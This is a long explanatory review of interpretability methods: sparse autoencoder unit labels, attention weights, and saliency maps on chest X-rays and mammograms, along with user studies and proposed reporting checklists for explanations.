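A user looking for a particular concept needs a unit that matches it. *SAE-Audit* (2026) looked for the unit that best matched each of many attributes of clinical trials, using half of the trials to choose the unit and the rest to score it. The average F1 was 0.399, although 28 attributes had a unit that scored above 0.7.

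A label can also be accurate without identifying one unit. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 units that experts had labelled by hand and found that 82.1% shared their label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" applied to 101 units in 18 layers of two models. Many of the labels concern grammar, so labels for a random sample of units might overlap less. But "the model uses its plural-noun unit" is ambiguous if there are dozens of them. McCann suggests testing whether a label separates texts that activate its own unit from texts that activate a similar one. A label that fits both units equally well would score about 0.5, no better than guessing.

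### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

Even an accurate label isn't evidence that the network learned the concept. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of each model, which differed in their token embeddings and other weights.

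| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Untrained | Random | Random, as they were before training |
| Randomised | Random | Random, with the same mean and variance as the learned weights |
| Randomised except embeddings | Learned | Random, with the same mean and variance as the learned weights |
| Noise control | New random numbers each time a token occurs | Learned |

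For 100 units from each SAE, a language model with 70 billion parameters wrote labels based on examples that activated the unit. It then used each label to classify new examples. In one test, it judged whether the marked words in a text were the ones that activated the unit. In another, it picked out the texts that contained activating words. The score was the AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5.

In many settings, the scores for trained and random networks were similar, and for the largest model their curves overlapped. The noise control scored close to chance, so the test can detect when there is no pattern to describe. The trained and random networks were also closer to each other than either was to the control on measures of how well the SAE reconstructed the activations. Heap and colleagues also trained SAEs on ten times as much text for two models and got similar results.

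The likely reason, as with the probes on random copies of BERT, is that a random network still represents each word consistently. An SAE can therefore find a unit that is active mainly on one word, such as "tasks", and a language model can describe it. Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers may even make such patterns easier for an SAE to separate, and their small simulations give this some support.

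Other experiments did find a difference between trained and random networks. In one-layer transformers, Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that label scores clearly separated the two. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess-playing transformer than from a random one. Useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, don't correspond to single tokens, so a random network probably can't provide them as easily. The gap was also larger in the smallest Pythia models, where the random versions scored relatively poorly.

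Heap and colleagues found that the entropy of each unit's activation across tokens distinguished trained networks from random ones even when the label scores did not. A unit that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0, while one whose activation is spread equally over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained networks, as one would expect if units there respond to more abstract patterns, but stayed lower in random networks.

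High entropy alone isn't a sign of meaning, because the noise control had the highest entropy. Only the trained networks had some units with both high entropy and accurate labels so, as Heap and colleagues say, the experiment doesn't show that SAEs find nothing in trained networks. It does show that a high average label score can come from units that merely recognise words, so these scores, like probe results, need to be compared with those from random networks.

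### Partly random autoencoders

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE rather than the language model. Each SAE unit has a direction, the pattern it adds to the reconstructed activations when it is active. In one version, these directions started random and could move only a limited distance during training. The labels for this version's units averaged 0.88 accuracy, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE.

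"Random" is a little misleading here, because training could still change each direction as long as its cosine similarity with the starting direction stayed at or above 0.8. That allows a learned component of up to 0.6 in a direction of length 1, which is large in a space with thousands of dimensions. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, one type of SAE explained 58% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% after full training. When they fixed the weights that determine which texts activate each unit, only about 30% of units had a label accuracy above 0.7. Training therefore improves SAEs, although the usual scores can make the improvement look small.

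They also tested whether SAEs could recover 3,200 known features from artificial data. When some features occurred more often than others, as in real data, four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that an SAE's units match the features that produced the data.

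The results for real text are less negative. In *SAE-Audit*, labels for SAE units scored significantly better than labels for units with random directions. But using the SAE's units instead of the random ones made a classifier only 1.8 percentage points more accurate at predicting whether a trial would be completed (interval −1.2 to 4.9).

### Changing the unit

An intervention can test whether the network uses a unit as its label suggests. For example, Huang and colleagues describe a model that correctly completes "The year after 2000 is" and "The year after 2023 is". Researchers can record a neuron's activation on the first sentence and insert it while the model processes the second. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001.

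Huang and colleagues ran such swaps on groups of neurons for tasks involving numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. Choosing neurons by their GPT-4 labels worked about as well as choosing them at random, except for numbers, where it worked somewhat better. Choosing neurons whose activation followed the concept closely worked much better than either. So the layers contained neurons that affected the answers, but the labels did little to help find them. They found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough.

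A unit may still be relevant after a failed swap, because other units may carry the same information, as in the network with two pathways. A successful swap doesn't prove that the label is right. If raising the river unit makes a model write about water, that result fits "rivers", "boats" and "floods" equally well. The effect may also appear only at activations far above the unit's normal range.

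A program that can choose from tens of thousands of units can often find a combination that changes a model's output as intended, even if no unit in it has a clear meaning. Korznikov and colleagues used a standard test in which a program learns which SAE units to swap so that, for instance, the model places Paris in Japan but still has Parisians speaking French. Ordinary SAEs scored about 0.72–0.74, and SAEs with random directions still reached 0.57–0.62.

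The choice of which effect to measure also matters. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) tested SAE units that an earlier method had selected for predicting a model's mistakes on multiple-choice questions. The selected units predicted mistakes only slightly better than random units (AUROC 0.775 versus 0.761). Altering them shifted the model's preference between answers far more than altering random units did, but did not correct detectably more wrong answers. Someone who looked only at the size of the shift might conclude that these units cause the mistakes. The random units were also not matched to the selected ones for how often they were active, which may explain some of the difference.

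### Attention weights as explanations

Attention maps lead to a similar inference, that the model relied on the words with high weights. Jain and Wallace (2019) challenged this in *Attention is not Explanation*, using recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, with a single attention layer on top. The attention weights often correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of removing each word. For many texts, Jain and Wallace also found very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged.

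Two attention maps can highlight different words and still give the same output. The output of an attention layer is a weighted sum, Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, where aⱼ is the attention weight of word j and vⱼ is the information taken from that position. In "dreadful plot", a recurrent network may already have carried the negative judgement from "dreadful" over to "plot", so that both positions have a value of −2. Weights of 0.9 on "dreadful" and 0.1 on "plot" then give −2, and so do weights of 0.1 and 0.9.

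Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole networks to make similar predictions with different attention. They partly succeeded, but the new weights were less useful than the originals for guiding a simpler model. They also argued that an explanation doesn't have to be the only possible one. On some of the datasets, equal weights for all words worked about as well as learned ones, so those datasets could not settle the question.

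Even if other attention weights would give the same output, the actual weights may still have played a part in producing it. But saying "the model answered this way because it attended to this word" implies that the answer depended on that word, and the weights alone aren't enough evidence for that.

In transformers, how much a token contributes depends on both its attention weight and the length of the vector it passes on. A token with a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.1 makes a contribution of length 0.08, while a token with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 2 makes one of length 0.4, five times as much. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) found in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that BERT's special separator tokens often received high weights but contributed little, because their vectors were small.

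Image models have similar artefacts. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that large vision transformers reuse some patches of plain background to store information about the whole image. These patches appear as bright spots in attention maps, although they show nothing of interest. Giving the network a few spare tokens to store this information removed most of the spots.

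Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, also give high attention weights to some image patches that are irrelevant to the question. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *See What You Are Told* that removing these patches hardly affected the models' performance. A user who saw these patches lit up in an attention map and took them as the evidence for an answer would therefore have been wrong.

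Attention maps can still contain useful information. In Kuturin and colleagues' tests on AI-made images, attention rollout was much better than random choice at finding regions that affected the detector's score. They tested this by altering the image and measuring how the score changed, which is also the simplest way to check a bright patch in any other attention map. Blocking attention to the patch in a late layer is a weaker test, because earlier layers may already have copied its content to other tokens.

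## How accurate are maps in medical images, and do they help their users?

A radiologist can outline a tumour or a collapsed lung, so researchers can compare a map of a medical image with that outline. Some measure how much the two overlap. Others use the pointing game, which counts a hit if the map's brightest point falls inside the outline. Both scores measure how well a map locates disease, but they are weaker evidence about the network, because a map can miss the disease for several reasons.

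| Reason for the miss | Class score | Effect of replacing the diseased area with healthy tissue |
|---|---|---|
| The network used the diseased area, but the map doesn't show it | High | The score falls |
| The network overlooked the disease | Low | The score hardly changes |
| The network used something else, such as a marker on the film | High | The score hardly changes |

Only the first row describes an error in the map. The experiment in the last column would usually identify this error, although a network that uses both the disease and the marker may still score highly with only one of them. But Qiu points out in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) that localisation claims almost always rest on overlap alone.

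### Maps and radiologists on chest X-rays

The main benchmark with a human score is CheXlocalize (Saporta and colleagues, 2022), which uses chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others marked the same X-rays independently. These three are also scored on the pointing game, using the point they chose as most representative of the finding. According to *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025), the outlines cover ten kinds of finding, including support devices. Saporta and colleagues found that attribution maps located findings less accurately than the radiologists did.

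Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, made the same comparison with networks trained at a different hospital. They trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested both networks at the NIH, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. The table shows the hit rates of their Grad-CAM maps.

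| X-rays | Findings | Convolutional network | Vision transformer | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 191 | 48.7% | 18.8% | – |
| Stanford, all findings | 827 | 54.1% | 36.8% | – |
| Stanford, findings with a human score | 520 | 57.5% | 38.1% | 88.8% |
| Hanoi | 1,243 | 32.7% | 22.4% | – |

The averages combine very different results for different diseases. For the convolutional network, the brightest point was in the right place for 96.4% of enlarged hearts at NIH but only 5.3% of cases of pleural thickening (a thickened lining of the lung) in Hanoi. An enlarged heart covers a large area, while a thickened lining can be a thin strip. The network's last feature maps have only 10 by 10 positions, so each position covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels.

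Some of the maps probably missed because the network had not detected the finding. When Chapagai and colleagues looked only at findings that the convolutional network had reported, the hit rate at Stanford rose from 54.1% to 68.7%. For the transformer, the hit rate fell from 36.8% to 15.1%. Grad-CAM seems to suit the transformer badly, since the maps it produced spread almost evenly over the image and agreed poorly with those from LIME and SHAP.

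Overlooked disease explains very little of the maps' error in mammograms. Cerekci, Alis and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative evaluation of Saliency-Based Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) methods*, collected mammograms from 2,992 women, half of whom had breast cancer, and kept those of 748 for testing. Three radiologists drew boxes around the cancers using pathology reports. On images of 512 by 512 pixels, a map scored a hit if its brightest point was inside a box or within 15 pixels of it.

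| Method | Hit rate, all cancers | Hit rate, cancers the network detected |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 41% | 41% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 30% | 31% |
| Eigen-CAM | 35% | 36% |

The network detected 69% of the cancers. Even for those, Grad-CAM's brightest point fell outside the boxes marking them more than half the time. Either the maps were wrong or the network was using tissue outside the boxes, and we can't tell which from hit rates.

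### Hits that need no map

Organs are in roughly the same place in everyone, so a map can highlight the right area without containing any information about the patient. Qiu tested for this by turning each map into a box and comparing it with three copies of the same size, one shifted, one placed at random and one placed at the centre of the image. If a moved box does as well as the original, the map's success came from the size of the box and the usual position of the disease.

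Qiu used 984 boxes drawn by radiologists on NIH X-rays, covering eight findings, and counted an overlap of one tenth as a success. A fixed box succeeded on every enlarged heart by one of the two measures of overlap, so high scores on that finding mean very little. Class activation maps and Grad-CAM beat the moved boxes on only two to four of the other seven findings, depending on the network and the measure. On CheXlocalize, they beat the boxes on two or three findings out of eight to ten.

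The CheXlocalize radiologists did better than the moved boxes on between four and seven findings, out of seven or eight, when Qiu put them through the same test, scoring one group's outlines against the other's. The range is wide partly because the two groups drew differently. One group's outlines typically had only 68% of the area of the other's, and swapping which group served as the reference changed the result from seven findings out of eight to four.

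The size of the box also affects the maps' scores. At the usual threshold, half of the map's range, the typical box from a class activation map had 5.9 times the area of the radiologist's box. Even if such a box contains all of the radiologist's box, the shared area is only 1/5.9, or 17%, of the combined area. Raising the threshold to 70% of the range reduced the typical box to about twice the area of the radiologist's. The share of boxes with an overlap of at least 10% then rose from 53% to 59%, but the share with at least 50% fell from 14% to 7%, so either figure is hard to interpret without the threshold.

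In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) compared each patient's map with the average of all the radiologists' outlines from their training and validation images, which was the same picture for every patient. They tested eight attribution methods on 1,068 X-rays from a collection about pneumothorax (air around the lung) and 1,486 from one about pneumonia. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every diseased pixel ranks above every healthy one. The table shows the results for an Inception v3 network.

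| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst attribution method (smoothed Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of the outlines, same for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best attribution method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| A network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI, which adds up Integrated Gradients scores over whole regions of the picture, was the only method that did significantly better than the average outline. It was also one of the methods that failed the random-weights test, because its maps stayed too similar after Arun and colleagues randomised the entire network. XRAI takes its regions from the picture and not from the weights, which may explain both results. On the pneumonia X-rays, SmoothGrad and its Integrated Gradients version located the disease better with random weights than with trained ones.

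Arun and colleagues also trained two networks of the same design and compared their maps. For pneumothorax, the structural similarity between the maps ranged from 0.18 for SmoothGrad to 0.64 for XRAI, compared with 0.98 between the outputs of two networks trained to outline the disease. The outlining networks may score higher partly because their output is blank over most of the image, and the classifiers' maps may differ because the classifiers use different evidence. Still, Arun and colleagues reasonably advise anyone who wants to know where the disease is to train a network to locate it.

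A map can locate disease without depending on the classifier. Qiu made such maps by comparing each patch of an X-ray with the same patch in 1,000 other X-rays and highlighting whatever was unusual. The network used for the comparison was trained without diagnoses. Averaged over the eight findings, these maps reached a 10% overlap 50% of the time, compared with 48% for class activation maps and 53% for Grad-CAM. Multiplying the "unusual" map by a class activation map gave better overlap than either standard method. But the combined map was less faithful to the classifier than either of them when Qiu covered parts of the X-rays to test what the classifier depended on.

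### Do maps give away wrong diagnoses?

Hospitals might accept imprecise maps if a strange-looking map indicated a wrong diagnosis. Chapagai and colleagues tested this on 303,768 decisions per network, each about one finding in one X-ray. The test included many errors, since between 47% and 66% of the findings that the networks reported were false alarms, depending on the network and the hospital.

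They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest:

E = (share of the map's total score inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

If the chest covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the score, E is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. If the score is spread evenly over the image, E is 1. If doctors can spot errors by noticing that the map highlights areas outside the chest, false alarms should have a lower E.

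E values mostly didn't distinguish correct findings from false ones. For the convolutional network, typical values were between 1.55 and 1.67 for both, and fewer than 3% of findings had a value below 1. A correct finding had a higher E than a false one 48% of the time at NIH, 49% at Stanford and 62% in Hanoi, compared with 50% for guessing. The network's own confidence was a better guide, scoring 65% at NIH and 69% in Hanoi on the same measure.

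A hospital in Hanoi that kept only the more confident half of the findings would have reduced the share of false alarms from 57% to 42%. Keeping the half with the highest E would have reduced it to 50%. At NIH, the same rule would have raised it slightly, from 64% to 65%. Some of the NIH "false alarms" may have been real findings, because software extracted the labels from written reports, but the other hospitals' labels came from panels of radiologists.

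Combining E with confidence didn't help either. At a new hospital, it added at most about one percentage point on the same scale, even at the top of the confidence intervals. In Hanoi, it made the convolutional network's error detector worse. The detector had learned from the NIH data that more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to go with false alarms, but in Hanoi the relation was reversed.

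This is less surprising given how false alarms arise. In a network like DenseNet, the values in a class activation map add up to the class score (apart from a constant), so a confident false alarm must have high values somewhere in its map. These usually fall on a shadow in the chest that resembles disease, so the map looks sensible.

E is only one summary of a map, and no radiologists took part in the experiment. A person might notice that a highlighted shadow is an ordinary blood vessel, which E can't measure. User studies can test whether people do notice this.

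### Can people tell right answers from wrong ones?

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 experiments on several kinds of visual explanation, with 950 participants recruited online. In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird, the network's prediction and a Grad-CAM map, and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanation. Participants judged 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones to be correct.

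If the network identified 80 out of 100 birds correctly, a user would, at those rates, believe about 58 of the correct predictions and 13 of the wrong ones. Of the predictions the user believed, 81% would be correct, compared with 80% of all predictions. The maps were a little more useful for photographs of everyday objects, where people believed 70.8% of correct predictions and 55.2% of wrong ones.

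A second task showed four possible predictions for the same bird, each with its own map, and asked which was correct.

| Question about the four Grad-CAM maps | Network was right | Network was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which prediction is correct? | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| Which prediction did the network make? | 69.2% | 53.6% |

Guessing would give 25%. The maps did give people some information about the network, because people could often pick out its answer even when it was wrong. But they couldn't identify the correct answer in those cases. People probably reached the 71.2% in the first column by picking the network's answer, which happened to be correct, so that figure isn't evidence that they could check the network's work.

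People's confidence in a prediction had almost no correlation with how well the map located the bird or object, so a method with a higher pointing-game score won't necessarily help its users. Participants still liked having explanations. On average, they said they would give them up only for a network that was 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate, with the larger figure for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars.

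Maps may be better at teaching people how a network behaves in general. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested this in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, with 1,150 participants in three realistic scenarios. Participants studied examples of a network's predictions with explanations, then predicted its answers to new images without explanations. The maps' usefulness varied widely between scenarios, so a hospital or company can't assume that a method that worked in an experiment elsewhere will help its own staff.

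### Clinicians with and without maps

Most participants in these experiments were not experts, and a doctor might get more from a map of a medical image than someone who knows little about birds gets from a map of a bird photo. To separate the map's benefit from the prediction's, a study should compare doctors who see only the network's prediction with doctors who see the prediction and a map.

The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment of this kind in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with the network's predictions and 88.5% with both the predictions and SmoothGrad maps. Over the 875 readings in each condition, the predictions added about 45 correct answers. The maps added about 7 more, which was not a significant improvement, and some of those may be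 due to practice because the neurosurgeons used the maps last.

The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM highly for being understandable and trustworthy, but such ratings don't show that anyone made better decisions. Arun and colleagues mention a study in which eye specialists thought highly of guided backpropagation, a method whose maps can look the same for a trained network and one with random weights.

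*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a more favourable result. Three radiologists read 912 CT images, first on their own and then with Grad-CAM maps. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they took about 25% less time. The maps were unusually accurate, with their brightest point inside the tumour 91% of the time.

Maps this accurate could plausibly help a radiologist find a small tumour. But the radiologists always read the plain images first, so when they were quicker and more accurate with the maps, they had already seen the images. The study also didn't test how well they would do with the network's prediction alone. A better test would give half the readers the maps in the first round, and give some readers only the prediction.

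### When the model is biased

An explanation matters most when the model is systematically wrong, because a doctor who trusts the model will keep making the same mistake. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, deliberately built such models. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, clinicians in 13 US states each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the model's predictions with image-based explanations and 231 to see only the predictions.

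With a normal model and its explanations, diagnostic accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher than without AI. With a systematically biased model, it was 11.3 points lower, and Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not reduce the harm. (The gain of 4.4 points combines the effects of the prediction and the explanation, so it isn't a measure of what the explanation added.)

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations clearly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. An accurate map was not enough in this case, because the clinicians also had to notice that the highlighted area was irrelevant to the diagnosis, realise that the model was unreliable, and disregard its answer. On average, they didn't do this often enough to make a difference.

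### Looking for a shortcut nobody has described

Engineers have more time than doctors, and many use maps to look for shortcuts (spurious features) before anyone relies on a model. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how well this works in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, every image of one class contained a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

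To check whether a network had learned a shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues added the shortcut to clean images that the network had put in other classes and measured the share that switched to the class linked to the shortcut. If adding the tag switches 180 of 200 hand X-rays to "before puberty", the score is 0.90. They called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all the shortcuts.

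They then made maps of images with the tag and measured each map's structural similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A useful method should score high for the spurious network and low for the normal one.

| Method | Hands, spurious network | Hands, normal network | Dogs, spurious network | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
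| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag both when the network relied on it and when it didn't. For dogs, the maps for the two kinds of network were nearly indistinguishable, and plain gradients highlighted the tag slightly more for the normal network. An engineer who treated a highlighted tag as proof of a shortcut would therefore have raised many false alarms about sound models, though we can't say how many because these similarities are not error rates. The watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues had much the same result, and Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem rules out a general guarantee for SHAP and Integrated Gradients on this task.

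The maps did worse with the blurred background. No method reliably showed that a network depended on it, even when the researchers knew what to look for. Some real shortcuts, like a blur, have no outline that a person could circle on an image. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner.

If the engineer doesn't know about the tag, the test images may not contain one, and then no map can highlight it. The researchers compared maps of clean images from spurious and normal networks to see whether anything else revealed the shortcut, and concluded that nothing did. Their figures are less clear. For three of the four methods the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak on their own scale, so the maps did differ. But an engineer normally has one network and nothing to compare it with, and Arun and colleagues found differences at least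 that large between two networks trained in the same way.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score for this ability that works for heatmaps and other types of explanation. A good score would mean that the explanation contains the information, but someone would still have to recognise it.

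Adebayo and colleagues tested this with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some received a warning about possible shortcuts.

| Explanation | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
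| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

These are median ratings. The maps made people more cautious, but a 3 is the middle of the scale, not a rejection. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the spurious model. TCAV measures how much a class score depends on a concept that the user has defined, so it can reveal that a model relies on hospital tags only if someone thinks to test for them.

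### How to confirm a discovery

Maps have still led people to real faults. Adebayo and colleagues cite Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who used LIME to show that a network was recognising wolves by the snow behind them. Maps also led people to the metal tokens in pneumonia X-rays and the photographer's watermark on pictures of horses. Each map suggested a fault that a person might never have thought to check for, and the suggestion was specific enough to test.

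One can test whether a network relies on a hospital tag by adding the tag to X-rays that don't have it, removing it from X-rays that do, and seeing whether the answer changes. Adebayo and colleagues used this test to sort their networks, and it separated them clearly. Adding the tag moved more than 85% of the clean images to the wrong class for a network that relied on the tag and fewer than 10% for a normal one, although the maps of both networks highlighted the tag. An unrelated tag of the same size is also worth trying, since any strange object might change the network's answer.

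Clark and colleagues confirmed differently that their network relied on a watermark, by showing that it got worse at telling cats from dogs once the watermark was equally common on both. This method also works for shortcuts that nobody can paste into a picture. For example, if a network for hip fractures relies on the type of scanner, its accuracy should fall when each type is equally common among healthy and injured patients.

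## What should be reported along with a map?

Many of the ways a map can mislead are not visible in the map itself. A reader can't tell from a published heatmap which layer it came from, whether an untrained network would have produced the same pattern, or how many other maps the researchers made before picking this one. That information has to come from the accompanying text. Two research papers propose what the text should contain, and the reporting guidelines for medical AI cover a small part of it.

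### Six statements about an explanation

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as an estimate and recommends reporting its uncertainty. Few people would trust a clinical trial that reported an effect size without a confidence interval, and the paper argues that claims about networks deserve the same caution. The table applies the paper's recommendations to an invented study of how much a pneumonia detector depends on each patch of an X-ray.

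| What to report | What that includes | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The behaviour and inputs to explain, the questions to answer, the form of the explanation and the measure of error | How far does the pneumonia score fall if healthy tissue replaces some of the patches, in X-rays from this hospital? The explanation is one number per patch |
| Residual error | How wrong the best explanation of this form still is | Adding up the numbers misses the real fall by 0.08 on average |
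| Uniqueness | Whether the evidence singles out one explanation and, if not, all those that fit | The experiment always replaced two of the patches together, so only their combined number is known |
| Uncertainty | Variation across random seeds, datasets and analysis choices | The number for the lower right lung is 0.30, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Null models | Results for comparison systems that lack the mechanism | In 20 copies of the network with random weights, that number never exceeds 0.05 |
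| Scope | Whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or about a mechanism, and which alternatives remain open | Causal, but only for this network and this kind of replacement |

Uniqueness is probably the least familiar of these. For example, in the network with two pathways to one answer, three circuits passed the same test. A researcher who ran only that test should report all three, not just the one the software happened to return. Asking fewer questions can't solve this, because it can only leave more explanations that fit.

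*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* allows researchers to choose the target, even one that makes their favourite explanation rank first, as long as they disclose the choice. They don't have to write the target as a formula, but they should be able to state it if asked.

Reporting only the final choice of method and settings does little to rule out a chance result if the researchers tried many others. Suppose someone applies five attribution methods to four layers, and each of the 20 maps has a 5% chance of highlighting the lesion by accident. If the maps were independent, the chance that at least one would highlight it is 64%. Maps of the same image are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but a reader who sees only the best map can't correct for the others. Psychologists addressed a similar problem by preregistering studies, which means recording the analysis plan before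 seeing the results. For a map, researchers would fix the method, layer and threshold in advance.

The paper exempts studies of what users understand and exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses rather than test them. This seems reasonable, since a LIME map that highlights the snow in a picture of a wolf can raise a suspicion without a statistical test. But the exemption should depend on how the claim is worded, even if the study is labelled exploratory. It is an observation that the map highlights the snow, but the claim that the network recognises wolves by the snow is a finding and needs correspondingly stronger evidence.

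### Ten items for attribution methods

Sarpong and Commey propose a more specific checklist for additive attributions, intended to let another researcher reproduce the scores and judge whether they suit the user's question. No professional body has adopted it as a standard. The last column gives an example of the error each item guards against.

| Item | What to state | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
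| R1 | The model, its training data, the input and the exact output explained | Confusing a class score with a probability: a cat's stripes can raise the score for "tabby" but lower its probability |
| R2 | What counts as a feature, and how the display treats signs, scaling and thresholds | Missing a region with a large negative score because the display deletes it |
| R3 | The baseline, or the distribution that supplies it | Treating a comparison with black as a comparison with an average image |
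| R4 | What "absent" means, or how the method alters the input | Concluding that the model uses a feature that merely correlates with one it uses |
| R5 | The path and number of steps, or how the method samples sets of features | Stopping too early: for 1 − e^(−5x) from 0 to 1, a single step that uses the slope at x = 1 gives 0.03 instead of 0.99 |
| R6 | Which axioms the method satisfies | Assuming that the scores add up to the output when they don't |
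| R7 | The sample size, seeds, approximation error and variance | Reading meaning into a ranking that changes on the next run |
| R8 | The result of a test with random weights or shuffled labels | Crediting training with a pattern that an untrained network also gives |
| R9 | At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability | Trusting a map because it looks sensible |
| R10 | The known failures that could apply here | Overlooking, for example, that two of the features are strongly correlated |

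Sarpong and Commey regard dependence on the baseline as a fault only if researchers don't report the baseline, or present their result as the only correct attribution. Leaving out the baseline can matter because switching from a zero baseline to an average one can change the sign that Integrated Gradients gives most features.

The same information helps when two methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey suggest checking that both explain the same output and use the same features, then comparing their baselines and definitions of absence, and then measuring each method's approximation error against a run with more samples. A researcher should report a real disagreement only if all of these match.

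They also fill in the checklist for two imaginary studies. Each takes only a few lines, but the examples show that a complete report can still leave gaps. One study uses SHAP on a credit-risk model made of decision trees. Its report lists 1,000 reference samples from the training data and no sampling error. The calculation is exact for those 1,000 rows, but another 1,000 would give slightly different scores. Redrawing the reference rows often changed the top feature in Hwang and colleagues' experiments, although those experiments used 100 rows, and the random variation with 1,000 would be about a third as large. The report also mentions a comparison with "random weights". Decision trees have no layers of weights like a neural network's, so a reader would need to know what the researchers randomised.

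The other imaginary study applies Integrated Gradients to photographs. Its report specifies the baseline (a heavily blurred copy of the image), the 200 steps and an integration error below 1%, but it gives an insertion score of 0.74 with nothing to compare it to. If a map of the image's edges scored 0.73 on the same network, 0.74 would be poor evidence of faithfulness.

Item R6 could mislead readers who assume that every listed axiom is a merit. Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness and linearity, and Bilodeau and colleagues used those properties to prove that its scores can't guarantee better answers than guessing would for some simple questions.

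A Grad-CAM map also needs its layer reported, which none of the ten items covers. A map from an early layer can look quite different from one made at the last layer. The version of the explanation software is worth stating too, since a misplaced normalisation step in Captum once produced large errors for DeepLIFT. Neither proposal has a separate item on how the researchers picked the images in their figures.

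### What medical guidelines require

A reporting guideline lists what researchers should disclose about a study, but it doesn't set a minimum standard for the results. *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) is the current version of a widely used guideline and has 44 items. A panel of doctors, AI scientists, journal editors and statisticians helped develop it.

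Under item 31, authors who use explanation methods should describe them, give their parameters and say how they validated the methods in their own study. The parameters could include the layer, baseline and threshold, but the item names none of these, so an author might reasonably leave some out.

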